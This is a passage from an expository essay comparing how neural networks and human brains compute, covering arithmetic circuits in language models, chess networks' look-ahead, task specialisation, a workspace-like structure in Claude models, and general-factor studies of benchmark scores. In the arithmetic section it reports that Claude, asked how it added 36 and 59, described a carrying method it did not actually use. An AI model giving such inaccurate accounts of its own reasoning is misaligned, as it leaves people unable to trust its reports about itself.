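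The three grid-cell modules that could encode a corridor of 60 positions work on the same principle. This similarity between a rat and a network would come from the mathematics of repeating quantities, so any system that handles such quantities efficiently might share it.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Unlike Nanda's networks, language models learn arithmetic from text that people wrote. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other works only on the last digits and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can get the right answer without carrying.

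When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign of this method in the computation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. A model's description of human-like steps is therefore poor evidence that it took those steps.

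The part that handles 6 and 9 was also active in quite different texts. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict the minute an observation would end. In a reference to a journal, it helped predict the year of publication from the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the part for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was adding.

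In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a form of the clock in three other language models. These models represent a number by its approximate size and its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test this, they inserted activity rebuilt from this description alone into the models. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the right answer by up to 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the real activity and 3.1 for a curve of similar complexity with no circles.

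Kantamneni and Tegmark's account is partly compatible with Anthropic's, since a circle that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit and the approximate size gives an estimate. They also mention a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, who attribute arithmetic in the same three models to a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons. The two accounts may differ partly because they describe the models at different levels. Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons in one layer of Llama do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, and that these neurons fall into groups, each responsible for one circle.

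The circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 are one way the models resemble people, because they suit numbers written in base ten. The mathematics of addition doesn't favour ten, and Nanda's network used circles unrelated to it. Llama uses base ten even for months, where twelve would be more convenient. The models almost certainly learned base ten from human text, so the resemblance is specific to people but isn't evidence that the models calculate as people do.

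### How people add

Most adults know the one-digit sums by heart, but they don't always answer from memory. In a 1996 study by Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues, adults reported remembering the answer on about 70 per cent of trials and otherwise counting up or using a sum they knew better. People use several methods to add two-digit numbers in their heads, such as adding the tens first or turning 36 + 59 into 36 + 60 − 1.

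People also seem to have separate processes for exact and approximate arithmetic. In 1991 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who could no longer do exact arithmetic. He accepted 2 + 2 = 5 but rejected 2 + 2 = 9. Healthy people reject a wrong sum more quickly if it is far from the right answer, or if it is odd when it should be even.

This resembles Claude's two paths, and schools don't teach it, so the model is less likely to have copied it directly from explanations in text. But combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit is efficient for any system that has to answer in one go. There is also little reason to think healthy adults combine the two as Claude does. Someone adding 36 and 59 usually works step by step and uses a rough sense of the total mainly to catch mistakes.

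The school method of addition is easier to compare because its steps are known. A child adding on paper starts from the right and so knows each carry before adding the next column. Language models write numbers from the left, so they have to anticipate carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that they do this by looking only one digit ahead. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so this rule predicts no carry into the hundreds and a first digit of 3. But the carry from 7 + 5 raises the 9 to 10, so the correct answer is 402.

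The school method also works for numbers of any length. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a small Llama model after extra training on addition. The last digits of the two numbers were easy to read from its activity, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent. Even when its internal information was better, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than in training. Few people can add long numbers in their heads either, and a model that writes out its working can follow the school method step by step. These experiments compare human calculation with the arithmetic a model does without written steps, and there the algorithms look different.

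### What chess networks have learned

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so any human concepts in its network can't have come from imitating people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues tried to detect such concepts at each layer of the network and at many points in training. They used concepts that people had written into the program Stockfish, such as king safety and how freely the pieces can move, and many became detectable. According to a summary by Nanda and colleagues, AlphaZero acquired many human concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and rediscovered human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000.

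The value the network in effect placed on each piece also settled near the values given in beginners' books. This is good evidence that the network converged with human players, but mostly on facts about chess. A rook is worth more than a bishop because of how the pieces move, and any player that didn't account for this would lose. Probing also can't show that the network uses these concepts when it picks a move.

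In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues used patching to look for something closer to a procedure. They studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, with its tree search switched off. They chose puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one failed to solve. For each puzzle, they altered the position so that the solution no longer worked, then copied the network's activity between the two versions one square at a time.

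The square to which the player would move on the next turn, after the opponent's reply, often mattered far more than most of the others. A probe could also read this later move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy. A network could in principle choose a good first move without representing what came next, so this result provides evidence about the algorithm that wins could not. The result applies to puzzles with one clear line of play, and Jenner's team did not claim to have found a general search procedure.

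Diogo Cruz extended the work in 2025. He reported that the same network analyzes more than one line of play and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also reported that how far ahead it analyzes depends heavily on the position.

These findings suggest that a network playing chess "without search" may still look ahead internally. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves from 10 million games. Without a search procedure, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster strength, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. But Stockfish had used search to produce the evaluations, so the network had learned to approximate the results of searching. Its rating doesn't show whether it does this by recognising patterns, by looking ahead internally as Leela's network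 appears to, or both.

### How masters choose a move

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud. Grandmasters found better moves than weaker experts but didn't look much further ahead. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds. A master could put most of the pieces back if the position came from a real game, but did hardly better than a beginner if the pieces were placed at random. Masters seem to recognise familiar groups of pieces and associate them with moves worth considering.

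Later work gives look-ahead a larger role. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues found in 2023 that people plan further ahead as they get better at a simpler board game.

Masters and chess networks both seem to recognise promising moves and look some way ahead. The likeness is real, but any player that can't examine every sequence of moves needs some way to concentrate on the good ones. AlphaGo's engineers built in the same combination by joining a policy network to a tree search. This likeness is therefore weak evidence that a network has found something specific to people.

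Masters' shortcomings are more distinctive. De Groot's players came back to the same line several times, going a little deeper each time, whereas a network evaluates all its options in a single pass. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong players a position with a familiar way to win and a shorter, less familiar one. Many found the first and missed the second. These players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first idea. If a network missed the shorter win only when the familiar one was available, it would share this weakness. Because good chess doesn't require the weakness, this would be much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a shared sense of what a rook is worth.

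### What these methods can miss

Researchers can miss a network's algorithm if they describe its activity in the wrong terms. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use a mixture of every possible pattern, while those that learned addition used a few neat circles. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the apparent mess came from the analysis. In arithmetic that wraps around to zero at a prime such as 7, every number except zero is a power of a single base. With base 3, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying 2 by 6 only requires adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis ordered the numbers by their exponents, the neat patterns appeared and revealed that the network multiplies by adding exponents.

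Probing for human concepts is similarly limited, because it can only find ideas that people already have. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) instead extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were unusual in human play and taught them to four grandmasters through example positions. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. A list of the human concepts in AlphaZero therefore leaves out some of what makes it strong.

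Explanations of how large language models do a task are also incomplete. *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's paper on the method used in the study of 36 + 59, explains that the researchers trace the steps in a replacement model, which swaps parts of the original for components that are easier to read. Anthropic acknowledges that even for short prompts this captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools.

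The part that remains hidden could include other ways of reaching the same answer. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare a language model to a jury that must return a single verdict, though its members work in relays and some reason well and others badly. They argue that a model's answers come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, and that several combinations of them may be enough for one task. Human minds may also contain many processes, but in people the abilities that make up an understanding of something usually go together, so someone who can explain a thing can normally also reason about it. Inferring one ability from another in this way is riskier for language models.

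Llama answered 82 per cent of the questions about months correctly when the interval was no more than a year, but it could not do the equivalent sums when Feucht and colleagues posed them explicitly as arithmetic modulo 12. Someone who saw only its answers about months would probably have credited it with a skill it didn't have.

The evidence about people is far less detailed than the evidence about networks. Nobody can copy the activity of a chosen group of neurons from one person's calculation into another's. Psychologists have to work from answers, reaction times, eye movements, the effects of brain damage and what people say they did. People's explanations of how they reached an answer can be wrong, as Claude's was.

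## Studies of how a network's parts divide the work

Brains and language models do many jobs, not just one like addition or chess, so researchers can also compare their functional organisation, the way they divide these jobs among their parts. Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo relied on an assumption about the brain's organisation, that the cortex runs one algorithm that generalises well.

### One cortical algorithm and many specialised regions

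The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation. The areas for sight, hearing and touch have similar layers of cells, wired together in similar ways. He suggested that these areas do different jobs mainly because they have different inputs and outputs.

Experiments on ferrets gave some support to the idea that different areas of the cortex use the same learning algorithm. From the late 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. Cells in the auditory cortex then came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur trained rewired ferrets to go one way for a light and the other way for a sound. When a light could reach the cortex only by the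 rewired route, the ferrets still responded to it as a light. The rewired cortex was cruder than a normal visual cortex, with a less orderly map of angles. These experiments show that one sensory area can learn to do much of what another does if it receives the other's input. They don't identify the algorithm or show that the brain also uses it for mathematics.

Brain scans show a good deal of specialisation. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, describe four networks of brain regions that support higher-level thought. One handles language, and another, the *multiple demand network*, handles formal reasoning, including mathematics, logic and computer code. People use a third to work out what others think and feel, and a fourth to predict how physical objects will behave. Almost every healthy brain has this broad layout.

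The cortex can have specialized regions and still use one learning algorithm, because the same algorithm can produce different specialists if regions receive different inputs. The locations of these specialists can also vary. Some people process language mainly in the right hemisphere, with no apparent impairment, and children who lose a hemisphere to epilepsy surgery can develop close-to-normal abilities with the other. Specialization conflicts with the idea of one algorithm only if that idea means that every piece of cortex is equally suited to every job. That is unlikely, since the specialized networks are in much the same places in almost everyone, which suggests that inherited wiring influences which region does each job.

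Specialisation makes it harder to infer general intelligence from a mechanism that a program shares with the brain. If people are capable of so much partly because several specialised systems work together, a program could learn as the cortex does and still lack most of what makes human intelligence general.

### Estimating every neuron's effect at once

A transformer's layers share one design, a single training procedure adjusts them all, and nobody assigns a job to any neuron. Han and colleagues tested whether large language models nevertheless divide their work as the brain does.

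The researchers had to find the neurons that matter for each task. Activation patching would have required testing one neuron at a time. One of their models, Qwen2.5-32B, has nearly 1.8 million neurons of the kind they studied, so testing them all would have taken that many runs for every pair of questions.

They used *attribution patching* instead, which estimates all of these effects together. The researcher starts with two questions that differ slightly and have different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". She runs the model on both and records every neuron's activity. She then calculates how much a small increase in each neuron's activity would change the model's preference for "are" over "is". Neural-network software can calculate this for all the neurons in one backward pass through the network. Each neuron's score is

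$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on each question, and *L* is the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. The table shows three invented neurons.

| Neuron | Activity for "keys" | Activity for "key" | Effect on *L* per unit of activity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
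| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Only neuron A both responds to whether there is one key or several and affects the model's choice of verb. Neuron B responds to the plural, but the model doesn't use its response to choose the verb, while neuron C affects the choice but doesn't respond to the number of keys.

The score is an approximation because it assumes that each additional unit of activity has the same effect. Han and colleagues therefore checked the scores by changing the neurons directly.

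### Forty-six tasks in six models

The study tested six models on 46 tasks. Eight tasks were about language, such as choosing the right form of a noun. Twenty involved formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short Python program prints. Nine were about the physical world, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine were about people, such as how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition. The models came from four families, dated from 2024 and early 2025, and had between 24 and 123 billion weights. They did about equally well in all four domains.

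For each task, Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

In Qwen2.5-32B, each task's list of most important neurons has about 1,770 entries. At the average rates of overlap, two tasks from the same domain would share about 400 of these neurons, and two from different domains about 100. Two lists of randomly chosen neurons would share about two. Tasks from different domains therefore overlap less than tasks from the same domain, but far more than they would by chance. Even two tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of these neurons.

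To check this directly, the team ran the model on one task after identifying the neurons most important for another. They gave those neurons the values they would have had on the alternative version of the question being run. For example, if the neurons for adding numbers also help the model follow a Python loop, giving them the values from a loop with fewer repetitions should make the model answer incorrectly. This kind of ablation reduced accuracy by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

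| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within the domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Accuracy lost within the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has 20 tasks, so it accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairings and much of the headline figure. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the overlap was statistically significant, but the difference in the ablations was not.

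The ablation also feeds the neurons misleading information instead of just disabling them. When the team set formal-reasoning neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to zero, accuracy in that domain fell by 6.2 points, compared with 32.9 under the original ablation, so the model mostly worked without them.

The division is sharpest among the most influential neurons. Lists of the top 5 per cent overlapped by 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. Longer lists inevitably narrow this gap somewhat, but the narrowing also suggests that the network has a few specialised neurons among many that contribute a little to everything.

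### What else could group the tasks

Physics questions mention objects and social questions mention feelings, so the models might have grouped the tasks by topic. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. The model did well on the language tasks but almost never got both versions of a reasoning question right, because it usually chose the same answer for both. The analysis separated language from everything else in GPT-2 but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

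The researchers concluded that the finer division depends on a model's ability to do the tasks. That may be true, but the GPT-2 control supports it less than it seems to. If a model's output hardly changes when "won" becomes "lost", attribution patching has little to detect, so GPT-2 might show no grouping even if topic explains the grouping in larger models.

Direct controls for word meaning are more convincing. The team measured in four ways how similar the tasks' questions were, from counting shared words to using a network trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. They then tried to recover the four domains from each measure. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, neuron overlap scored 0.78 and the best of the four measures scored 0.39. Two tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their questions predicted. This effect was about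 a third as large with the sentence-meaning measure as with the others, so meaning probably explains part of the result.

These controls cover the questions but not the answers. The scores come from the point just before the model answers, when it may be choosing between two numbers, two verb forms or two emotions. Arithmetic tasks could therefore share neurons because those neurons help to select numbers. However, the formal tasks also included programs that print words such as "apple", and sums written out in English, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. A physics question with a numerical answer would help to show whether the neurons are shared because of the type of answer or the type of task.

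Han and colleagues also chose tasks that are clear examples of human categories, which makes a clean division easier to find. They acknowledge that many of these tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner, so which brain network a task engages is often a hypothesis. The grouping procedure did not use the tasks' domain labels, so the categories did not guarantee the result. But the researchers set the number of groups to four, and with these tasks they were unlikely to find groups that mixed the human categories. They suggest using the models to predict which brain network a new task will engage. Correct predictions for tasks that are hard to classify would be much better evidence of a shared organisation.

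### The same division with different algorithms

A language model and a brain can divide work in similar ways and still use quite different algorithms. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic and code share neurons in language models, much as both engage the multiple demand network in people. But the studies of arithmetic described earlier found models adding by representing numbers on circles and making rough estimates, whereas people count up, recall sums or carry digits.

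Han and colleagues think the division arises because jobs interfere with each other. A reader of a detective novel may have to parse a sentence, guess at a motive and work out the path of a bullet all at once. If the same neurons carried all of this, the signals would be hard to tell apart, and learning more about bullets could damage what the network had learned about motives. If they are right, brains and networks have converged on a solution that suits almost any system with several jobs. In 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues found that even a convolutional network trained to recognise both faces and objects divides into two parts. A similar division is therefore only weak evidence for a more specific shared mechanism.

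Neuroscientists have suggested that brains specialise because using few neurons for each task saves energy. The study's models specialised even though nothing in their training penalised active neurons, so specialisation doesn't require pressure to save energy. A uniform design with a single learning procedure can therefore produce specialised neurons, which removes one objection to Mountcastle's proposal. Unlike the brain's specialised neurons, however, the models' neurons for the three kinds of reasoning are mixed together in the same middle and late layers.

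### Other ways to divide a model

In an earlier study, *The LLM language network* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues used the neuroscientists' contrast described above to identify language-selective units, and showed that these units matter for language tasks. According to Han and colleagues, the results were mixed when AlKhamissi's team extended the approach to reasoning.

The difference in method may explain the disagreement. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units by how strongly they responded, but a unit can respond strongly without affecting the answer, like neuron B above. Attribution patching estimates a unit's effect on the answer. The disagreement still suggests that language is the best-supported part of the division, and that the evidence for separate kinds of reasoning depends more on the method used.

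In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) started with the models' activity instead of four brain networks. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. They then grouped features that responded to similar tasks into "parcels", a term for the areas on a brain map. One parcel responds to contradictions between statements.

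The researchers tried between 10 and 300 parcels, and 270 scored best on a combination of criteria such as how distinct the parcels were. Parcels in one model often had counterparts in another. The right answer was less likely when the researchers suppressed parcels linked to an ability than when they suppressed unrelated ones. The parcels improved predictions of people's brain activity during language comprehension, particularly in regions that combine information from several sources.

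This is further evidence that activity in language models has a reproducible structure, but weaker evidence that the brain has the same structure. The number of parcels depends on the scoring criteria, and Sun and colleagues still used human categories to interpret the parcels, including a hierarchy inspired by a classification of educational goals. They also say that the comparison doesn't imply biological equivalence.

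### A workspace shared by specialists

Specialised parts need some way to exchange information. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain does this through a *global workspace*. In his theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, mostly without our awareness. A small part of what they produce enters the workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processes, so that a person can talk about it, remember it or use it to solve a new problem.

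Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version of global workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the workspace as a network of neurons with long connections, especially dense in the front of the brain and other regions that combine information. The workspace can hold little at once, so contents compete to enter it. When something gets in, activity rises suddenly and spreads, which they call *ignition*. A picture shown too briefly to notice causes only a limited response that soon fades.

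The theory is about which information a person can report and use. Whether such access is enough for subjective experience is a separate dispute.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They began with activity that makes a model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, resembles attribution patching in using the effects of small changes, but it averages them over a thousand texts:

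$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's activity at layer ℓ and position *t* in a text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average measures how a change in the earlier activity usually affects the later activity. The researchers combine this average with the model's fixed method for turning last-layer activity into word scores, which lets them list the words that activity in a middle layer tends to make the model say. They call the part of the activity described by a small number of these words the *J-space*.

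### Interventions on the workspace

In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements produced the intended new answer for 70 per cent of 50 prompts of this kind.

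They also tested whether different processes can use the same content. They replaced "France" with "China" in sentences about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the Chinese answer each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

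Routine processing depended much less on the J-space. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

A broader ablation removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position in a range of layers. Its heaviest form reduced accuracy on questions like the one about the spider to nearly zero. It also badly affected translation, summarizing and sonnet writing, but had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice exam questions or finding answers in a passage. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. Anthropic's public summary, that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions",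 is therefore too sweeping.

These interventions are much stronger evidence of how the models are organised than answers alone, but they leave much of the algorithm unknown. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths. This sequence shows the order of the steps but not how the model adds 4 and 17.

### Which parts of the theory match

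The table compares the main features of the theory with the findings.

| Feature in the brain theory | Finding in language models |
|---|---|
| People can report the contents | Present, but the lens selects for it |
| Many processes can use the contents | Supported by the replacements and by the model's weights |
| Little room | About six unrelated words at once, one or two in any one layer |
| Sudden, competitive entry | Partly shown |
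| Separate specialised processes | Not shown |
| Loops that sustain the contents | Absent within a single pass through the model |
| Dedicated neurons | Not found; the J-space uses the same units as other activity |

The researchers used reportability to find the J-space, so the match on reportability is not a discovery. The other matches are more interesting, because the lens does not guarantee that the same activity also carries the steps of silent reasoning.

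The team looked for ignition by blending the input for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the blend, but from about two-fifths of the way through the model, it switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of this kind after reading a draft. They accept that the result points to a system with limited capacity, but say it remains unclear whether the limits resemble those of people.

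They also note that a brain can sustain a thought through loops of activity. Within a single pass, a transformer's activity only moves forward through the layers. It can look up what it computed earlier in the text, or write something down and read it back, so it may not need to sustain a thought as a brain does. Dehaene and Naccache regard the missing loops as a key difference, but think the many layers and the words the model writes may partly make up for their absence.

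People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more. Gurnee and colleagues found an apparently similar weakness in a model. A concept appeared in the J-space more often when they told the model to ignore it than when they didn't mention it. This may not be good evidence of a shared mechanism, because the word's presence in the prompt could be enough to explain the result. Merely mentioning the concept had almost as strong an effect as telling the model to concentrate on it.

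The distinction between flexible and automatic tasks is a more serious problem. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that "automatic" could be defined for language models as not needing it. Under that definition, automatic tasks would bypass the workspace whatever the experiments showed. The claim needs an independent test, such as using people's behaviour to predict which tasks the ablation will spare.

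Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark. They are among the people best qualified to judge the comparison with the brain, but the discovery also supports their own theory, and Anthropic invited their commentary. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's closed models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model, which is a useful start but falls well short of replicating the main experiments.

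A common format for passing information around is useful to any system that has to answer unpredictable questions about what it has read. It is therefore plausible that the model resembles the brain because both converged on the same broad plan, which they could do without sharing the steps of any particular task. The findings also fit loosely with those of Han and colleagues, who found partial specialists in other models, though nobody has yet shown those specialists exchanging information through a J-space.

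### When the advance is in one task

Researchers could study how these models divide the work because each model can do many things. AlphaGo only played Go, and its engineers had fixed the main division of work in advance. It had no language or social reasoning to keep separate from Go. It also had little use for a global workspace, since it never had to use its information about a position to answer an unexpected question.

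GPT-2's results support the same conclusion, subject to the reservation already made about that control. The division between kinds of reasoning appeared in models that could do all of them, so it may accompany a broad range of abilities, and success at one task is not evidence of it.

When a broad model improves at one task, researchers could check which parts changed. An improvement in neurons that serve only physical reasoning would give less reason to expect progress elsewhere than an improvement in how the model holds and combines intermediate results. Researchers couldn't tell these apart from the task score. The gain might also not involve the workspace, or J-space. For example, Claude can track the length of a line of text and break it in the right place without the count entering the J-space, where it appears only when a question calls for it.

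## Statistics on whether one gain predicts others

Researchers can test the last step of the inference, the step to general intelligence, without knowing how a network works inside. They give many models many tests and check whether models that do well on one also do well on the others.

### A general factor and two tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He explained this with a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. The simplest version of the model, applied to language models instead of people, is

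$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + s_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the score of model *i* on test *j*, $g_i$ is the model's position on the general factor, and $s_{ij}$ is the part of the score specific to that test. The scores and the factor are both measured in standard deviations from the average. The *loading* $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test reflects the factor. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

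Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the general factor correlate at 0.72. If one model scores a standard deviation higher than another on the first test, we should expect it to be 0.9 standard deviations higher on the general factor, and so 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 higher on the second test.

This forecast applies to two models picked from the same population, not to a model that engineers have deliberately changed. Suppose extra training raises a model's score on the first test by one standard deviation. If the model has only practised that kind of question, so that just the specific part improves, the expected gain on the second test is zero. If the training works entirely through the general factor, the factor has to rise by 1/0.9, or 1.11, and the expected gain on the second test is 0.89. The tests correlate at 0.72 in the wider population either way, so a forecaster can't use the correlation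 to tell which kind of gain has occurred.

### Factor studies of language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 among people. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores, whereas in people it usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent. But nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and none tested spatial ability, so the set was narrower than a full intelligence test for people.

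In a smaller study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found abilities to be less unified. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and next-word prediction. Together these factors explained 82 per cent of the variation and correlated with each other only moderately. Models that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at next-word prediction, so a change that improves one ability may harm another. However, 29 models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly.

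Other researchers have used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied it to 77 models. One component captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and three captured about 97 per cent. The researchers also used components of this kind, calculated from weaker models' results, to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, which were outside the original tests. This is good evidence that scores on simple tests can forecast other abilities. But programming ability mattered most to the prediction, so it helped to know which abilities a model had as well as how capable it was overall.

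More recent models show the same broad pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. Because the index assumes one dimension, a rise in it is not evidence that only one exists. Better evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which reports that a model's index value predicts its actual scores well. It also reports that the first component in a principal component analysis of the underlying scores captured about half of the variation.

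### Size, release dates and related models

Part of the correlation between test scores comes from model size. If two tests each correlate at 0.7 with size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, the first principal component of test scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

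In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2026) found that adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation across 19 tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explained some of the correlation, but most of it remained.

Kearns also argues that the general factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared. An analysis that included size, and allowed for scores flattening out near the top and bottom of a test, produced two large factors instead, which accounted for 41 and 36 per cent. But a third analysis made the same allowance without including size and got almost the same result, 41 and 37 per cent. The general factor therefore seems to have split because of how the analysis treated scores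 near the extremes, and adjusting for size seems to have had little to do with it. In all these studies, the number of factors could depend on a technical choice about how to measure a score.

Release dates have a similar effect to size. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but notes that models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test. METR's time horizon results, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explained 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five tests. With the steady improvement over time removed, it explained 77 per cent.

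Training data can also make scores in different subjects rise together when some models are trained on more text than others. A model trained on a larger share of the web sees more law, medicine and history, so its scores in all three will go up even if knowing law doesn't help with medicine.

Many models are also closely related. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public website, many of them copies or slight modifications of others. They removed near-duplicates in several stages, partly by looking for similar names, and got much the same results with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models. This is reassuring, but models with quite different names may still derive from the same original. Models with a shared origin, such as versions of Llama, are not independent observations, so the true uncertainty is larger than it would be with the same number of unrelated models.

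The general factor can still help with forecasting. A bigger model with more training data often improves at many things, so someone who knows that the next model will be bigger can reasonably expect broad gains. Expecting them is much riskier when a developer has kept the model the same size and trained it more heavily on one subject.

### Why a general factor is not an architecture

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores could correlate without any general ability behind them. If a mind has 100 small, independent skills and each test uses 50 of them, picked at random, two tests will share about 25. If each skill counts equally, the correlation between the tests is 25/50, or 0.5, which is close to the correlation between tests taken by people. A factor analysis of many such tests would find a strong general factor, although nothing in the mind corresponds to it.

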